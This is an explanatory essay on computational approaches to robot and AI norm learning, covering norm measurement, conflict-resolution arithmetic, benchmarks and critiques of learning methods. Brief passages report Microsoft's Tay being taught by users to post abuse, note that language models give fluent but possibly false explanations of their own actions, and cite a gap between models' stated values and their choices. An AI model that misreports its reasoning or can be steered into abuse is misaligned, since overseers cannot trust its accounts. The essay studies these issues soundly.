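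Malle's ratings can't show how prescriptions and prohibitions compare in strength, because each participant dealt with only one kind and he combined the two sets of ratings afterwards. "Called for" and "unacceptable" both scored 7.31, but no participant compared them.

Disagreement causes a worse problem. Suppose half of a community demands that guests take off their shoes and the other half forbids it. The average is 0.5, the same as for something nobody cares about. A 95 percent confidence interval helps only while the machine has little evidence. The interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.6 with answers from 100 people, and from about 0.47 to 0.53 with answers from 1,000. More evidence therefore makes a bitter dispute look more like a settled permission, because the interval measures the precision of the estimated average, not how many people comply.

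*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017), by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, used an earlier format that combined deontic logic with Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents incomplete evidence with intervals. These intervals also describe gaps in the machine's evidence, so the machine would still need a separate number for how prevalent a norm is. For disputed norms, it would need the whole spread of opinion.

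### When norms conflict

The fifth property is that when every available action breaks some norm, people resolve the conflict by demand, breaking the weaker norm to keep the stronger one. For a machine, Malle and colleagues point to an algorithm in Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018), which lets a robot temporarily suspend a norm. If the norm has weight w and γ is a discount factor just below 1, each time step t at which the robot suspends the norm adds γᵗ × w to the total violation cost. The robot chooses the course of action with the lowest expected cost.

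They tried this on a simulated vacuum cleaner that finds broken glass while a human is on the phone in another room. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not talking to someone who is speaking 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and not letting a human be injured 40,000. The discount factor is 0.99. The robot has three options:

- Vacuuming up the glass damages the robot and costs 200.
- Ignoring the glass costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, where 0.125 is the chance that the human walks in at the next step.
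- Warning the human takes one step to arrange, and the chance that the call is still going on by then is 0.8. The interruption therefore costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which makes 103.96.

The robot interrupts the call, which seems sensible, but this choice depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.995, the penalty would be 200 for leaving the glass forever and about 204 in total for the warning, so the robot would damage itself instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

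The same method can use the demand values from the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose a library shelf is tipping over and will fall on a reader in four seconds. A robot has a duty to shout a warning, with a demand value of 0.95, and must not make noise, with a demand value of 0.15. All the figures are illustrative. Each norm's weight is twice its distance from 0.5, so weights run from 0 to 1. The duty to warn then weighs 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, and the ban on noise weighs 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. The discount hardly matters over a few seconds, so it can be left out.

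- A one-second shout breaks the ban on noise for one second and costs 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.
- Silence breaks the duty to warn for four seconds and costs 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

The robot shouts, as it should. But if it can only sound an alarm that rings for six seconds, the penalty for the noise is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, and the robot lets the shelf fall because the long violation of the weaker norm outweighs the short violation of the stronger one.

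Kasenberg and Scheutz largely avoid this by giving injury 8,000 times the weight of interrupting someone. Ratings of demand don't provide such ratios. Malle says it is unknown whether the steps on his scale are even equal, and its lowest point means "a little bit", not zero. So a machine could use demand to rank norms but would need something else, such as the severity of the harm, to set the weights. Alternatively, designers could rank some norms strictly above others, so that no amount of noise could outweigh an injury. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention such an ordering as future work.

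### From a network of norms to a plan

The sixth property is structure. Malle and colleagues suggest that norms form a network, with strong or widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge. Links would show how likely two norms are to come to mind in the same context. They expect the norms for a particular context to cluster tightly, with short paths between clusters. The evidence is thin. In the 2021 study, people tended to name more widely shared norms earlier, but the correlation was only −0.26. Malle and colleagues acknowledged that features of a scene might bring several norms to mind together even if the norms were not directly linked.

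Some such organization would help with planning. In the 2019 proposal, prescriptions generate goals, and their demand sets the priority. Permissions confirm goals the robot already has, and prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal when that would involve a prohibited action or consequence. Checking every possible plan against every norm would be ideal but quickly becomes impractical. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million plans, and checking each one against 1,000 norms would take a billion comparisons. Resolving conflicts also takes a lot of computation. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, each norm can be kept or suspended, so 20 norms give more than a million combinations at every step.

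Malle and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the robot to a few contexts, such as those of a nursing home, and letting the prescriptions for the current context guide it. If someone gives it a goal outside those prescriptions, it can ask for clarification. People seem to do something similar. In the 2021 study, they took 1,087 milliseconds on average to accept a prescription that belonged to the pictured scene and 1,330 to accept one from elsewhere, perhaps because the picture had already brought the relevant ones to mind. They were no faster to accept prohibitions that belonged to the scene. People may recall a prohibition only when they consider the action, which makes sense because they don't need reminders about actions they aren't considering.

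Malle and colleagues call the right prescriptions safe to pursue, but a robot can pursue a good goal by bad means, such as pushing a resident aside to deliver medicine on time. A robot with the right prescriptions would therefore still have to check its chosen actions against prohibitions.

Programmers have since looked for practical ways to build norms into planning. In *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2023) argue for behavior trees as a promising approach with unsolved challenges. A behavior tree is a branching structure of conditions and actions that a robot runs through repeatedly as its situation changes. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes turning each norm into a tree of goals and plans. This would let programmers add norms to existing software for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions without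 modifying the platform.

### Recognizing the context, then and now

All of this depends on the robot knowing where it is and what is going on. Malle and colleagues describe two ways it might find out. It could collect enough features to conclude that it is probably in a library, and then activate the library's norms. Or each feature, such as a chair, someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, could activate its own norms, and the robot would rely on the right features occurring together. The robot could also combine the two, using a few active norms to infer a possible context and then looking for further signs of it.

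In 2019 Bello and Malle thought machines had become much better at classifying objects but could not yet recognize the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role performing a certain action in a certain space. They described this as "currently out of reach". Vision-language models, which take in images or video as well as text, have since made it possible to a considerable extent.

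In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 1,853 questions about first-person videos. In one video a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the model has to choose the most appropriate next action and the best justification for it, each from five options. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people. Without the video its score fell to 22.1 percent, so it was using the footage.

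In a sample of 100 tasks, Rezaei and colleagues attributed over 70 percent of the errors to reasoning about norms and under 25 percent to perception. This suggests that perception was no longer the main obstacle. The boundary between the two is blurry, though, because they count misreading the situation as a failure of reasoning, which is close to what Malle, Bello and Scheutz meant by failing to recognize a context.

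Relations remain harder than objects in some tests. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports that LaViLa, an older model, chose the right noun for a first-person clip 74 percent of the time but the right verb only 47 percent. Models can also confuse what is happening with what they ought to do, as a restaurant robot would if it copied the customers when it should be serving them. In a pilot for *EgoGapBench* (2026), researchers added an answer to 543 EgoNormia questions. A Gemini model scored 62.6 percent when the added answer described an action from another video, but 32.4 percent when it described an action visible in the same video. In the second case, the model picked the added answer about half the time.

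Newer models do better in settings where they have to act. *NormGym* (2026) scores agents on whether they complete a task and on "joint success". A planner that ignored norms completed every task but never achieved joint success. Claude Opus 5 completed about 96 percent of the tasks and had joint success in 51 to 55 percent, compared with 88 percent for people. A language model that already knew the norms reached about 90 percent, so the remaining gap seems to lie mostly in finding out which norms apply.

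## How the authors assess logic, learning and cognitive architectures, 2019 to 2026

Before a robot can find out which norms apply, it has to learn norms or have them programmed in. In the summary of *Computational Approaches to Morality*, Bello and Malle do not rank the methods for programming moral decisions, which range from widely used logical rules to newer reinforcement learning. Their most detailed criticism, in the 2019 paper they wrote with Scheutz, is of learning.

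Researchers often call a system top-down if it starts from stated principles, bottom-up if it learns from examples or rewards, and hybrid if it does both. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) use these labels in their survey, *Computational Machine Ethics*, but warn that classifying systems this way is partly subjective.

### Logic that looks at intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, took the logic-based work of 2006 further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits a harm that is a foreseen side effect of a good result, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose it partly because people's answers to moral dilemmas tend to follow it, whatever their background. In their program, an action passes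 if it meets four conditions:

- The ethical code does not forbid it.
- The good effects outweigh the bad by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not the means to the good ones.

They tried the program on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Each death counts as −1, so either action brings a net gain of 1, which exceeds the program's threshold of 0.5. The two cases differ only on the last condition. To test it, the program deletes every premise that mentions the victim and checks whether the other two still survive. With nobody on the side track, the agent can still switch the trolley and save them, so the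 victim's death was a side effect. With nobody to push, the trolley hits them, so the death was a means to saving them. The program therefore permits switching and rejects pushing.

A system that only adds up outcomes could not distinguish these actions. The program can also show which condition an action failed. Because its operator for "ought" ties obligations to situations, it avoids the standard contradictions of simple deontic logic, which were a problem for the 2006 method.

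But the deletion check is cruder than the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that it gives unintuitive results when the harm and the benefit involve the same object. This could be a serious problem in medicine. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that relieves pain but may shorten life, a textbook use of the doctrine. If the program deletes every premise about the patient, the pain relief disappears too. The check would seem to count the death as the means to the relief and forbid the drug.

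The program also needs information about what an agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other complies with the doctrine. They consider it impossible to verify a system whose inner workings are hidden, since anyone who asked what it intends would have to trust its answer. The 2017 version also cannot handle uncertainty. It applies a principle precisely, but someone else must first supply the facts, the intentions and the duties, including the duty to save the two people, which its programmers wrote into the premises.

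### Learning from cases that experts have judged

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's MedEthEx (2006) derives its principle from examples. It deals with one dilemma, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health care worker must either accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each option by how far it satisfied or violated the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. They also supplied the right answer for each training case, and a learning program searched for a rule that fitted the answers.

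From four cases, the program learned a rule that the worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or badly fail to do good. This rule also gave the expected answers in the other 14 possible cases, and it is short enough for a nurse to read and dispute. But the Andersons had already chosen the duties and done the scoring, and much of the disagreement in a real hospital would be about those steps.

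Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks to classify cases of killing and letting die as permissible or impermissible, without giving them an explicit moral principle. A network that classifies new cases correctly this way lends some support to particularism, the view that moral principles are at best rules of thumb and that people should judge case by case. But without an explicit principle, the network's answers also come with no justification.

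### Learning norms by watching people

Psychologists have used reinforcement learning to explain moral judgments. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, describes one system that assigns value directly to actions based on past experience, and another that calculates value from an internal model of cause and effect. The first would assign a low value to pushing a person off a bridge because pushing people has usually turned out badly, while the second would include the lives saved in its calculation. Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013) adds a third system, which responds reflexively to rewards and punishments.

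This may explain why an action feels wrong, but a newcomer to a community also has to learn what its members demand of one another. In 2019, Malle and colleagues distinguished four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What a learner can get from it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | The norm itself, and its strength from words such as "required" | People seldom state norms, and leave out much of the context |
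| Other people's behavior | How common it is to follow a prescription | People who obey a prohibition usually do nothing visible |
| Consequences of behavior | Signs of a norm, if an action costs the person something or benefits others | The learner has to infer goals and imagine what the person gave up |
| Approval and disapproval | Prohibitions, and how strong they are | People rarely praise ordinary compliance |

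Their example is a hot day at the beach, where many people stand in line for ice cream and many people eat it. Only standing in line follows a norm. An observer could guess this because people wait in much the same way but eat in various ways, and because they wait even though everyone would rather be served immediately. Seeing someone scold a queue-jumper would confirm the guess.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behavior. Malle and colleagues object that, without additions, it cannot distinguish what people do for themselves from what they do for the community, and that it misses norms that bind only some people. A program given data on a classroom of seated, silent students would classify the teacher, who walks around and talks, as breaking the rules. Programmers could fix this mistake by including each person's role in the data, but they would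 have to know beforehand that roles matter, as they would for every other distinction the program needs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a more practical problem. A robot that learns by experiment might take a patient's crutches before it learns that it shouldn't. It could practice in a virtual world, but Malle and colleagues suspected that building one might be as hard as building in the norms. Learning from disapproval alone is also a problem because somebody has to break a norm first, which seldom happens in a well-behaved community, where one would most like to train a robot.

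Their most general objection is that these programs learn how to behave without learning norms. Such a program can report that an action is best in a context, but not whether the reason is a norm, a habit or convenience. It also cannot recognize a conflict between two norms or explain how it resolved one. Malle and colleagues allow for exceptions, including algorithms by Kasenberg and Scheutz that extract explicit norms from observed behavior.

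### Built-in norms and a human teacher

Malle and colleagues thought a "hybrid" approach would be the safest and most effective for the foreseeable future. Researchers would find out which legal, moral and social norms apply to a robot's role and build them in. The robot would then revise these norms and add others through instruction, observation and feedback, and ask for advice when it needed to. Bad teachers are a danger, and Malle and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse within a day of its release in 2016. They reply that children have bad teachers too, and trust communities to make up for them. This reply is a little too easy, because a child hears from a few dozen people over many years, while thousands of strangers can reach a connected machine in an afternoon.

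Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a procedure. For a nurse's assistant, they would compile a starting set of norms by surveying people about the norms of hallways, break rooms and patients' rooms, and by consulting training manuals and hospital staff. The software then plays a game with people from the community. A teacher might tell it that it is at the front desk and has to take Ms. Jones her medication. It proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects them.

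The robot can make three kinds of mistake. If it mistakes the context, the teacher names the right one. If it lacks a norm, such as needing the chief physician's permission to collect pain medication, the teacher adds it. If it misjudges a norm's strength, for instance by walking through an open door without announcing itself, the teacher explains that announcing itself matters more than it assumed. The game would start as text and later move into virtual reality, despite the doubts of the year before. Those doubts carry less weight here because the robot already has some norms and a person corrects it, so the virtual world doesn't have to supply the right reward for every action.

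Malle and Rosen's group also changed what the robot tries to maximize. In standard reinforcement learning, an action's value depends only on the state it leads to, so blunt and polite delivery are worth the same if both leave the patient informed. In the 2020 design, norms give value to the actions themselves, and efficiency becomes one more norm, perhaps with a strength of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The robot is penalized for breaking a norm but not rewarded for following one, because otherwise it could accumulate endless rewards just by not crashing into objects.

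A full test had not yet been done in 2020. According to the publication list of the laboratory at Brown University, Chi and Malle studied in 2022 whether people prefer to teach a robot by instructing it or by evaluating what it does, and Rosen and colleagues combined both kinds of feedback in a learning algorithm that year. Chi and Malle reported in 2024 that interactive teaching builds and restores the teachers' trust, even when the robot learns imperfectly. In 2025 they found that the teaching method shapes what people expect, but that the robot's performance determines how far they trust it. It is reassuring that trust follows performance, but a hospital would also need to know how often the robot breaks a norm in situations its teachers never thought of, which trust ratings don't measure.

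### What a cognitive architecture adds

A robot could learn all the right norms and still judge people in ways they find alien, because it does not perceive or reason as they do. Modelers who use a cognitive architecture try to reproduce how people reach moral judgments as well as the judgments themselves. In *Two Models of Moral Judgment* (2018), Bretz and Sun used Clarion, an architecture that Sun, the handbook's editor, had developed. Clarion combines explicit rules and implicit associations with a system of basic motives. Bretz and Sun used people's motives to explain their answers to moral dilemmas, which a well-known theory attributes to a contest between emotion and reason. Their simulations reproduced the data behind that theory along with other findings.

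Bello worked on a narrower topic, the judgment that one thing caused another. Bello, Lovett and colleagues (2018), in *An Attention-Driven Computational Model of Human Causal Reasoning*, started from an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues. Participants watched a gray ball hit a red ball near a gate and rated how far the gray ball had caused the red one to go through, or prevented it. Before the collision, they often looked ahead along the path the red ball would have taken if nothing had hit it. Gerstenberg's group explained the ratings by supposing that people run a noisy physics simulation in their heads. Bello and colleagues pointed out that this did not explain how the eye movements came about.

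Their model receives the same video clips. It follows the red ball and sweeps its attention quickly along the path to predict whether the ball will reach the gate. If the answer is unclear, it sweeps again, more slowly and narrowly. The slow sweep gives the simulated eye time to follow, so the model makes more eye movements when the outcome is close. When the balls collide, the model relabels its prediction as something that would have happened, compares it with what did happen, and gives a rating of 0, 50 or 100.

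Across 18 clips, the model's causal ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match), the same as the physics simulation's. The less certain the model was, the more it looked ahead (a correlation of −0.69). The architecture's contribution was to explain the eye movements as well, using the same mechanism that produced the ratings.

This is a real gain, but it is still far from an account of moral judgment. Bello and colleagues translated the task instructions into model settings by hand, and they note that a third ball would make the task much harder. They also built the model to explain results that Gerstenberg's group had already published, so a correct prediction about new clips would be stronger evidence. In the case of the nurse and the overdose, an onlooker has no visible path to follow and needs knowledge of drugs and hospitals to judge whether the patient would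 have lived if the nurse had checked the label. An experiment that tracked what people attend to as they read about such a case, and compared it with a model's predictions, would test whether the same mechanism is at work.

### Which objections survive language models?

Language models avoid several of the problems that learning systems had in 2019. They learn from text, which describes many things an observer would never see people do. Laws, etiquette columns and complaints about neighbors, for example, are full of prohibitions. A language model can also state a norm, describe a conflict between two norms and explain why a teacher may walk around the classroom, so the objection that learners cannot express what they have learned no longer holds for these systems.

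Knowing about roles is different from applying that knowledge. In the EgoGapBench pilot, the Gemini model confused visible actions with appropriate ones, which is close to the classroom mistake. People also write more about disputes than about things everyone does without thinking, so how often a norm appears in print is a poor measure of how many people follow it.

A stated norm may not guide behavior either. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra asked language models how much they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or went against those values, across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The choices often didn't match the stated values, and the gap varied in size with the model and the situation. Because the models only answered questions in both parts of the test, it is clearer evidence of inconsistency than of misconduct.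 In NormGym, where agents have to act, a language model mostly followed the norms once they were available to it.

Language models' moral judgments can also be unstable. In 2025 Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with people on moral dilemmas. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Those models date from 2024 and stronger ones have replaced them, but the test is worth repeating because a norm that changes with the wording of a question can hardly guide anyone. The 2026 comparison with experts' judgments of blame suggests that newer models still fall short too.

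Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had accepted that asking a system for its intentions means relying on its honesty. Language models make the problem of hidden intentions worse, because they readily produce fluent explanations of their actions that may be wrong, and this fluency makes it easier to forget that we are relying on their honesty. The case for keeping explicit norms outside the model, where people can inspect them and check actions against them, therefore seems stronger than the case that machines can't learn norms from data.

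### Existing norms or fair agreements

All of this assumes that a machine should learn the norms a community already has. In a 2025 proposal called resource-rational contractualism, Sydney Levine and her colleagues argue instead that AI systems should act on agreements that the people affected would reach under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement each time would take too long, so a system would use shortcuts, some as simple as following a rule, and save the harder reasoning for cases that need it.

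The two approaches would often recommend the same action. Most people would agree to a rule about waiting in line, for example. The approaches differ over bad norms, such as segregated seating on buses, which the passengers sent to the back would not have agreed to. They also differ where no norm exists yet. In an earlier study that Bello and Malle cite, Levine and colleagues asked people whether a fisherman could use a powerful new hook. One hook would do no harm, but the fish would die out if many people used it. Participants objected more when many others wanted the hook too, even though those others were not going to use it. They seem to have asked what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook, a question they could consider without knowing any norm about hooks.

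A robot on the hybrid plan would have to ask someone about the hook, while a contractualist robot could try to reason out the answer. But the contractualist robot's designers would have to decide who counts as affected and what makes an agreement fair, and people disagree about both. Surveys can at least establish what a community currently demands. Malle's methods for measuring norms would also help a contractualist system find shortcuts and check whether its imagined agreements resemble those that real people accept.
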